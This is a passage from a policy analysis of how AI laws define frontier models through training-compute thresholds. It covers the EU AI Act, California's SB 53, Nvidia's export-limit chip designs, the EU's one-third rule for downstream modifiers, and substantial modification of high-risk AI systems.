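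This defense depends on the leading models continuing to grow. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that they would. Developers had been increasing the compute for reasoning training much faster than for pre-training, and within about a year reasoning training would no longer add only a little to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

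The evidence from 2026 is incomplete. Developers have the means to train larger models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. OpenAI retrained its base model from scratch for GPT-5.5. But companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and run experiments, so total spending doesn't measure the size of any one training run.

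Public estimates of the largest training runs have hardly changed since early 2025. Epoch AI reports that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, so at that rate the largest run would reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Informal guesses for the biggest models of 2026 are somewhat above 10^27 FLOP. Either growth has slowed or outsiders can no longer see it, and both possibilities are awkward for a rule that relies on developers' own figures.

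The compute threshold probably still covers every leading company, because each has trained at least one very large model. It is less reliable for deciding which of a company's models need attention, and it gives only limited warning about other developers. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. (Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.) If Z.ai, a Chinese company with restricted access to American chips, used less compute than those earlier leaders, a threshold set to cover only the leaders would have missed a model with similar cybersecurity abilities.

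### How Nvidia designed chips to fit export limits

No AI developer is known to have planned a training run around a legal threshold, but Nvidia has openly designed chips around one. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. It measures processing power by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the values it handles.

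| Chip for China | Reached the market | Limit it stayed under | Chip it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | 400 gigabytes per second between chips; limit 600 | A100, at 600 |
| H800 | March 2023 | 400 gigabytes per second between chips; limit 600 | H100, at 900 |
| H20 | Early 2024 | Processing score of about 2,370; limit 2,400 | H800, at about 15,800 |

The rule applied only to chips over both limits. Nvidia kept the A800's processing power at the A100's level, above the first limit, but slowed its connections to get under the second, so the A800 was legal to sell. Nvidia took the same approach with the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower connections did not prevent competitive training.

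In October 2023, the department dropped the connection limit and relied on processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. That stopped sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values. Its processing power under the rule is 148 times 16, or about 2,368, just under the lowest limit for a chip of its size. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, so it is well suited to running models that write long answers. The rule had targeted training just as reasoning models were making inference more important.

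The government told Nvidia in April 2025 that selling the H20 to China would require a license, then said in July that it would grant licenses. The A800 had been on the market for 11 months before the rule changed, and the H20 for more than a year.

The comparison with AI models has limits. Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, while a developer that stays below California's threshold mainly avoids reports and reviews, though stricter duties would give it more reason to stay below. A chip's specifications are also public, so officials could see at once what Nvidia had done. If a developer stopped training at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was avoiding the threshold or simply had a limited budget.

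### Delegated acts in the EU

The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission makes the change by "delegated act", a regulation it adopts under powers that a law has given it. This power began in August 2024, lasts five years, and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects.

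The Commission must first consult experts from the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. After adoption, Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Either can block the act but not rewrite it. Including the preparatory work, a change would probably take at least six months and could easily take a year.

The Commission had not used the power by September 2026, when *Beyond Training* listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. That order is questionable, because the Commission would need those criteria to address a dangerous model below the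 threshold. By April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

Bertuzzi describes the choice as one between adapting to the market and keeping the law predictable. A company that has built a compliance program around the 10^25 threshold doesn't want that number to change during a training run. Raising the threshold would also exempt models that may be no safer than before. The Commission could soften both problems by announcing a new figure well ahead and applying it only to training runs that start later.

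The Act calls for updates when "necessary", which leaves the timing to the Commission. Erben and colleagues propose regular review periods, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold. A fixed review date would at least force the Commission to explain a decision to leave the threshold unchanged.

The Commission can also act faster by updating its guidelines, which define what computation counts toward the threshold and include a section on their own review and updating. It could, for instance, start counting part of a teacher model's compute toward a distilled student. This would put more models above the 10^25 threshold without changing the threshold itself, although a provider could ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the new counting method fits the Act.

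### California's annual review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These recommendations are meant to keep the law focused on models and companies at the frontier. As of early December 2026, the original 10^26 threshold still applies.

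The department can only advise. If it recommends a new threshold in January 2027, a legislator has to introduce a bill, both houses have to pass it and the governor has to sign it. Ordinary California statutes take effect on the following January 1, so the new number would normally apply from 2028 at the earliest.

The statute also sets criteria for the definition. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. The department must also consider federal and international definitions. These instructions favor another fixed compute figure, because a threshold that rises with the largest model would be harder to predict, and a test of what a model can do would usually have to wait until after training.

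If California changed its threshold, New York and Illinois would still have 10^26 in their own statutes. Developers would face different thresholds until those legislatures changed theirs too. This gives the department a reason to leave 10^26 in place even if it has become a poor measure of the frontier.

### Amending the law itself

A legislature can change the number, but it can also replace compute with another trigger, rewrite the duties or add a category that the original drafters hadn't thought of. For example, Parliament and the Council added the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models to a proposal that the Commission had published in 2021 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The final law appeared in July 2024 and will take full effect only in 2028.

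Amendments can be faster. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated July 8, less than eight months later. Lawmakers had a firm deadline because the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply that August. An aging compute threshold creates no such deadline, because the old number continues to apply. The EU threshold was still 10^25 after the amendments.

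New York replaced the RAISE Act even faster, within about three months, because the governor and legislators had already agreed on the change. The loss of the distillation clause shows the main risk of reopening a law, which is that a bill to correct one number gives opponents a chance to remove other provisions. Supporters may therefore prefer an outdated threshold to a new debate.

### A threshold that moves with the largest models

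A relative threshold covers any model trained with at least a certain share, such as one-tenth, of the compute used to train the largest model so far. The threshold rises whenever someone completes a larger training run, so no official has to notice that it has become outdated.

Such a rule would keep the number of covered models fairly steady. Epoch AI separately projected how many notable models each year would use more than 10% of the compute of the largest run. The historical median is three. Epoch AI's median scenario reaches 11 a year in 2030, compared with a total of 235 models above a fixed threshold of 10^26. But its aggressive scenario reaches 56 a year, because many more companies would be able to train near the frontier.

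A relative rule could be stricter or more lenient than today's fixed thresholds. If Grok 4 is the largest run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of one-tenth would be 5 × 10^25. That is five times the EU's threshold but half of California's, so California would cover more models than it does now. If a company has secretly completed a run of 3 × 10^27, the threshold should be 3 × 10^26, three times California's current figure. The regulator therefore needs reliable reports of every developer's largest run, but developers treat those figures as trade secrets.

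The threshold is also hard to predict. A company may start a training run above the threshold and finish below it because a competitor has trained a larger model. Lawmakers could apply the threshold in force on the day a run begins, but the company would still need to know that figure. A regulator could publish it, but that would also reveal roughly how large the leading company's model is.

The largest model is also not always the most capable. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used a lot of compute without clearly outperforming the best models from rival companies. A relative rule would let a model like that raise the threshold for everyone, including companies with better models. It would also worsen the under-coverage described earlier, because each new compute record wouldexempt older models that are still just as dangerous. A fixed minimum could keep them covered, but the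 number of covered models would then start growing again.

None of the main AI laws uses a threshold tied to the largest training run. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule from January 2025, came closest. It restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the exemption would have widened whenever a developer released a stronger open model. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, so nobody learned how well the exemption worked.

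### A definition kept by a technical agency

A legislature can describe the models it is concerned about and let an agency maintain the technical definition, instead of writing a number or formula into law. The agency could combine training compute with other evidence and adjust the mix as methods change. In the United States, one candidate for this role is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

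The federal government tried this once, when Executive Order 14110 put the Commerce Department in charge of the definition in October 2023. The department had full authority to change the number, but the rule it proposed in September 2024 kept the order's interim figure of 10^26. It had not issued a final rule when the order ended in January 2025, so the figure had not changed in almost 15 months.

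The order was easier to undo than a statute would be, and the technology had changed less by September 2024 than it has since. Still, an agency has to follow the same slow rulemaking steps for a small update as for a new rule. Congress could allow a shorter procedure for changes to the technical definition. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would have to grant this power clearly.

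Companies may object that an agency with broad discretion could impose expensive duties on them with little warning. People worried about AI risks may fear that an agency under political pressure will define the frontier so narrowly that the definition covers almost no one. Legislators seem to prefer a number they can see when they vote. Maldonado argues that the legal definition should move with the frontier, but the House draft she discusses would write a threshold of 10^26 into federal law.

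An agency could also make a relative threshold more practical by collecting confidential compute reports, calculating a threshold from them once a year and publishing a rounded figure several months before it applies. Developers would then know the number before they started training, and no legislature would have to vote on each change. The agency would still need another way to cover distilled models and small models that reason at length before answering, because an updated compute threshold would still not include them.

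## When EU law treats an updated general-purpose model as the same model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as a single model. Once that model has crossed the EU's compute threshold, the duties that came with its first release also apply to later versions, even if the updates don't cross the threshold themselves. The provider also keeps some advantages of the first release, apparently including an August 2027 compliance deadline for older models. A different test applies when another company modifies the model, and few modifications are large enough to meet it.

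### One pre-training run, one model

The AI Act regulates models without specifying exactly what distinguishes one model from the next. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), this leaves it unclear whether the Act covers certain modified models. In section 2.2 of its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that the distinction is difficult because providers develop models through overlapping techniques such as distillation, quantization and merging. It therefore interprets "model" broadly.

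On this reading, a model's lifecycle begins when the provider starts the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs beforehand don't count. Anything the provider, or a contractor working on its behalf, later develops from that run is part of the same model, whether before or after release.

If OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 share one base, the Commission would treat them as one model and the retrained GPT-5.5 as a new one, regardless of the products' names.

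The amount of later training makes no difference either, although the Commission first planned otherwise. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) reports that under earlier working documents, a provider's changes to its own model produced a distinct model if they used more than a third of the original training compute. The final guidelines apply that test only to changes made by other companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, concludes that a provider's later development is now "never a new model".

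Suppose a provider spends 3 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and later adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The draft would have treated the result as a new model, but the final text treats it as the same model, and would do so even if the reinforcement learning had used more compute than the pre-training. Developers have been expanding reasoning training quickly, so the draft test could have classified updated models as new fairly often. It would also have given providers a reason to split their training into rounds just under the one-third threshold.

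The final rule leaves some hard cases. A provider might enlarge a trained model and then train it on trillions more tokens. This develops an existing model, but it could also count as a foundational run in its own right. It is also uncertain when a distilled model is new. A student that goes through its own large pre-training run is most naturally a new model, while a pruned copy of the teacher is the same model, so the same duties apply. But the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary, and its rules on counting compute allow for a student to be the same model as its teacher. A regulator could use this to argue that some students are the same model as their teacher, which would bring them under the stricter regime regardless of their own compute.

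A provider could also challenge the Commission's whole approach. Recital 97 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says that companies may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and it doesn't exclude the original provider. The EU's Court of Justice could therefore reject the Commission's reading.

### The duties that carry over

The guidelines specify what the provider must keep doing as the model changes. The six-month interval in the table comes from Clifford Chance's account of the Commission's template for training summaries.

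| Duty | What happens with a later version |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model | The provider updates the existing documents |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | The policy continues to apply, and one policy can cover all the provider's models |
| Public summary of the training content | The provider updates it if new training data makes this necessary, every six months or sooner for a significant change |
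| Assessing and reducing risks (systemic-risk models only) | The work continues throughout the model's life, with fuller reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions |

A provider therefore can't avoid these duties by renaming a model or training it further, and nobody has to decide whether each release is a new model.

Under EU law, a provider places a model on the market only once, when it first makes the model available in the EU. Releasing a later version from the same pre-training run doesn't seem to restart the duties tied to that first release. For example, the provider of a systemic-risk model would not have to notify the Commission again and could update its existing risk report instead of writing a new one.

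A provider has less freedom if the Commission has exempted its model from the stricter rules, accepting that the model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. An update that made the model much more capable would probably count as such a change.

### When a provider must reassess an updated model

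"Regular intervals" and "key decisions" leave much unspecified. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more precise instructions. Its Safety and Security chapter is voluntary and covers only systemic-risk models, but the Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way to show compliance with the Act.

A company that has signed the chapter must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, before placing a model on the market. The report describes the model and its tests, and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

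The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The chapter gives several examples:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has occurred.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different kinds of systems.
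- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence suggests that the original tests were materially inaccurate.

The second example covers changes that a count of training compute would miss. OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 with more thinking time, a month before the code appeared. Under the code, OpenAI would have had to assess before releasing it whether the extra thinking time undermined its case that o3's risks were acceptable.

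If the company has changed the model deliberately, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before the changed version reaches the EU market. The assessment involves identifying the risks, analyzing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adding safeguards and assessing the model again. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also says a provider must do this before a significant update. The company can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. For changes it didn't make itself, such as newly discovered abilities, it has a "reasonable amount of time".

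Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at points they choose in advance. These points can depend on elapsed time, training compute, inference compute or the number of people with access.

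A fast release schedule makes this difficult. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for most evaluations in a full assessment. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of a new model about every 25 days, a company would have to evaluate several models at once or rely heavily on earlier results. It would also have to judge for itself whether each change was material, and a company in a hurry has a reason to decide that it wasn't. The AI Office can question that judgment only if it notices the change.

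### Lighter testing for similar models

The code reduces some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The comparison is between individual versions, so a new version can be compared with an earlier version of the same model.

The older version must qualify as a safe reference model. It can do so by having completed the full assessment with acceptable risks, or simply by having been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The company must also know enough about how it works, and must have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The newer version must then meet three conditions:

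- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

If the newer version qualifies, the company doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study it. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-month updates. The company must still do its own assessment of the model before release. This makes sense for a distilled student that is weaker than its teacher, because outside evaluators would probably learn little from testing it.

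The arrangement is less convincing for a long series of small improvements. Suppose version B is slightly better than version A and qualifies as similar. Once B's own assessment is complete, B can serve as the reference for version C, and C for D. D may be much more capable than A even if each step was minor, and the chapter doesn't require the company to compare the two. An outside evaluator might not have examined any version since A. Requiring a new outside evaluation after a certain number of versions, or a certain total gain, would fix this.

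### The August 2027 deadline for older models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. For models already on the EU market by that date, Article 111(3) gives providers until August 2, 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines, this extension covers those models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

The extension appears to cover later versions of a model too, because one pre-training run counts as one model. Suppose a provider put a model on the EU market in June 2025, added reasoning training that October and released two more upgrades in 2026. None of these versions would have to comply until August 2027, even though a competitor's new model with the same abilities would have to comply from its first day on the market. If the provider started a new large pre-training run, the resulting model would also have to comply from its first day.

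No court has confirmed this interpretation of the text. Clifford Chance thinks the guidelines lend weight to it but leave the question partly open, and advises companies to look at all the available guidance. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European Commission repeats the 2027 date without explaining how an upgrade affects it. It also explains there that the Act covers older high-risk systems only if someone significantly modifies them. Lawmakers included no such condition for older general-purpose models, which supports the longer extension.

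The purpose of the extension supports the opposite reading. The Commission doesn't expect providers of older models to retrain them, or to reconstruct information about past training data, when this is impossible or disproportionately hard. But a provider that gathers new data in 2026 can keep proper records from the start. A court could therefore apply the later deadline to the original training but require immediate compliance for whatever the provider added after August 2025.

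OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the cutoff. If OpenAI built it on a base model that was already on the EU market, the whole series up to GPT-5.4 might have until August 2027 to comply. If the base model was new to the EU market, the duties applied immediately. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the base model for outsiders to tell which is the case.

The advantage is temporary, since providers retire models quickly and lose it when they do a new pre-training run. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still lists August 2, 2027 as the deadline for older general-purpose models. From that date, it will no longer matter when a model first went on sale.

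### The comparison with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long had to decide how much an aircraft can change under an old approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. Fifty years later it approved the 737 MAX by amending the same type certificate, the document that approves an aircraft's design. Under US rules, a significantly changed aircraft must generally meet current safety standards. But the manufacturer can keep meeting older standards for parts that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting current ones would be impractical or add little safety.

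The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, which crashed, killing 346 people in total. The amended certificate was one problem, and Boeing's poor assumptions about how pilots would react were another. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators recommended that authorities evaluate every change as part of the whole aircraft.

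A company updating an AI model could make a similar mistake. The code of practice lets it reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The company might conclude that new reasoning training and a new tool each add little risk, without testing what the model can do with both. Assessing the complete updated product would catch this but take longer.

The two systems differ in who decides. The FAA can require a new type certificate if it finds a change extensive enough, and airlines can't fly the changed aircraft until the agency approves it. The Commission has no such test for a provider's own updates, and it doesn't approve models before release. But an amended type certificate can preserve old standards for decades, while the EU's extension for older models ends on a fixed date.

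### When another company changes the model

Many companies adapt models that they didn't develop. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* estimates that the EU probably has thousands of modified versions, ranging from small adjustments to extensive retraining. The Commission calls these companies downstream modifiers and doesn't want all of them to take on a model provider's duties.

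A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it isn't.

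It can be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the original provider's online service, because the provider may still control the weights. The Commission would consider that control, among other facts, in deciding which company made the change. If the original provider did, the result is another version of the same model and the one-third test doesn't apply.

A modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties. It must document its modification, including new sources of training data. Its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data it used. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too. The modifier must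 then notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

Clifford Chance concludes that a modifier that significantly changes an older model after August 2, 2025 should have to comply for its modified version immediately. The original provider could apparently make the same change and, under the extension for older models, wait until August 2027 to comply.

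The Commission gives several reasons for the one-third threshold. It expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to matter to regulators and customers, and to use enough data to raise copyright questions. It also thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the model's risks. The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

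### Testing the one-third rule

The rule gives some odd results for very large models and for several modifications in a row.

| Original training compute (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Limit (FLOP) | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 | No |
| Unknown, for a systemic-risk model | 9 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 3 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 by one company, then 0.9 × 10^25 by another | 1 × 10^25, then 1.3 × 10^25 | No, for either company |
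| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | No |

In the first case, the modifier uses nine times as much compute as the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, which would cost roughly $90 million. If it had trained a model from scratch with that compute, it would have faced the stricter duties. Because it started from a larger model, it falls below the threshold for modifiers and has none of a model provider's duties. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider should have foreseen the effects, which is a lot to expect when another company carries out $90 million of training.

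In the second row, the same modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute. Its limit is then 30 times lower, so it becomes a provider. This encourages modifiers to look for a figure, which they can often calculate for open-weight models from the published number of parameters and training tokens. But two companies making identical changes can have different duties because one had better information.

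In the third case, the two companies together use 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 60% of the original compute. One company that did the same work in a single modification would be a provider. The second company's limit is higher if the "original model" is the version it received, but its modification is below the limit under either reading. If the limit does rise this way, three successive companies could each add just under a third of the compute of the version they received, leaving a model with almost 2.4 times its original compute (4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3 ≈ 2.37) and no new provider.

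In the last row, the modification brings the model's total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. If the original provider had done this training, it would have had to notify the Commission. If another company does it, the training falls below the one-third line, so that company isn't a provider and doesn't have to notify anyone. The original provider's model is still below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could designate the modified model as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to learn that the model exists and work out who is responsible for it.

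The Commission has some room to correct these results, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model. It could therefore treat the $90 million modifier as a provider. But it would need evidence of what the modification had changed, and a company that had relied on the published figure would have a strong complaint.

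### Alternatives to a compute test

A small amount of training can also make a model more dangerous, for example by removing its safeguards. Hacker and Holweg therefore sort modifications partly by type in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. According to the summary in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, insubstantial modifications include changing a system prompt, minor fine-tuning and connecting a model to a searchable document collection. Substantial ones include major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). *The regulation of fine-tuning* also sets out a hybrid legal test that combines a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risks.

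Sorting modifications by type would catch a company that uses very little compute to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. But it would also catch a small business that uses a little reinforcement learning to make a model more polite, and giving that business a provider's duties would be hard to justify. The hybrid test could separate the two companies, but only if someone assessed the risks of each modification, and the Commission wanted to spare most modifiers that work.

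A lower threshold would be simpler. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a 15% threshold for counting fine-tuning. If it were used here, the $90 million modifier and both companies in the third case would become providers, since each used 30% or slightly less of the compute behind the model it received. The threshold would still miss the removal of safeguards with little compute. Adding together the compute for all modifications since the original release would also cover the third case, without lowering the threshold for companies that make a single small change. Each modifier would have to pass on its compute figure to the next.

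Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that original providers use contracts to limit the kinds of modification they allow, and to specify that a customer releasing a modified model under its own name becomes that model's provider. The contracts could also require modifiers to cover fines for their own breaches. These terms suit commercial models better than open-source ones. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties only if anyone can freely modify and distribute them, so an original provider that imposes restrictive terms could lose its exemption.

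The European Commission doesn't appear to have revised the rule in 2026. Mayer Brown gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text, and the Commission's page lists only the version of July 18, 2025. The AI Office has since published answers to common questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under these answers, a modifier's duties may depend on how much it changes the model and how much operational control it has over the result.

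The AI Office has also begun collecting evidence. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission expects more modifiers to cross the one-third line as they spend more on compute, and has promised to review the guidelines in light of enforcement experience and court rulings. Modifiers that stay just below the line are not providers, however, so requests addressed to providers won't reach them directly.

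## Substantial modification of high-risk AI systems in the EU

The EU AI Act treats new versions of high-risk AI systems differently from new versions of general-purpose models. A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". Whether a change is substantial depends on what it does to the system or its purpose. The amount of computation doesn't matter, so there is no equivalent of the one-third rule for modified general-purpose models. A provider may therefore have to show compliance again after a short edit to a system prompt but not after a large round of retraining.

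### High-risk systems and conformity assessments

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a component that affects a product's safety, and existing EU safety law requires an outside body to assess that product, as it does for some medical devices and lifts. A system can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

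The European Commission reads the employment category broadly. Under its draft guidelines from May 2026, the category includes software that scores CVs, even if a human makes the final decision (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *AI Act Update*). It also includes software that helps decide promotions or pay, but not software that allocates office space. A provider can still classify a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work. The provider must document its reasoning, and the authorities can overrule the provider's classification.

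High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A *conformity assessment* shows that a system meets them. Providers of medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in the existing product law, which may involve a notified body, an independent organization officially authorized to carry out such assessments. For most purposes on the Annex III list, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, as The Art of Service, a publisher of compliance guides, explains. A hiring tool therefore doesn't need approval from anyone outside the company before it goes on sale.

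Providers also have few technical standards to assess their systems against. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows official EU standards, but according to European Parliament Research, only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The rest were still in development.

### The three parts of the definition

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. A change must meet three conditions:

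- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into use.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The provider largely defines the intended purpose, including the "specific context and conditions of use", through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that describes a narrow purpose has less to assess at first, but more of its customers' later changes will fall outside that purpose.

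It is harder to say when a change "affects" compliance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes changes that alter how well a system meets the requirements and so change its risks. On that reading, a retrained system could be substantially modified even if it still passes every test. The AI Act's explanatory Recital 128 goes further, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A provider could argue that the article requires an actual effect and that a recital can't override it.

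The concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product law. The Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on that law, treats a modified product as new if (1) the modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee, (2) it also changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk, and (3) someone then supplies the product or puts it into use. Software updates generally count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

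Under the Blue Guide, an update that only makes a product safer would not normally count as a substantial modification, because it neither creates a new hazard nor raises the risk. The AI Act's definition is not limited to changes that do either. Read literally, it could cover a correction that makes a hiring tool fairer, because that affects how well the tool meets the Act's requirements. A provider that wants to correct bias quickly should therefore plan for such corrections in its initial conformity assessment.

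The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does. Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act looks at whether an update opens new routes for attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. CERRE recommends the guidance's method, which combines a list of factors with worked examples, as a model for the AI Act. The same update can still be a substantial modification under one law but not the other. For example, retraining that makes a hiring tool less fair might create no new security risk, but it would matter under the AI Act.

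The AI Act's test depends on a change's effects, so it can apply even when a model's weights stay the same. CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidance cover changes to the model, the system around it (such as its prompts and tools), its safeguards, and human oversight. A company that stopped having staff review a tool's rejections could therefore substantially modify the system without changing the software.

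### A new assessment and sometimes a new provider

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user and is not resold. The Blue Guide allows the provider to reuse tests and documents for anything the modification didn't affect.

According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a customer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, puts its own name on one, or gives an ordinary AI system a new, high-risk purpose. The new provider must then carry out the conformity assessment, possibly for software it didn't write.

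The original provider stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, specifies what this help includes. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing where relevant. Authorities can fine a provider that refuses. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

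This arrangement depends on someone noticing the modification. CERRE finds that a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider, and a provider with many customers may be unable to see what each of them does. A customer could become a provider without realizing it, while the original provider continues to treat the system as its own.

### Changes planned in advance

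A change that the provider foresaw or planned in its first assessment is not a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to CERRE, these changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

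This lets a provider update a system often without repeating the whole assessment. It also gives the provider a reason to write the first assessment as broadly as possible. CERRE calls this a strategic choice because it determines how much reassessment the provider and its customers must do later.

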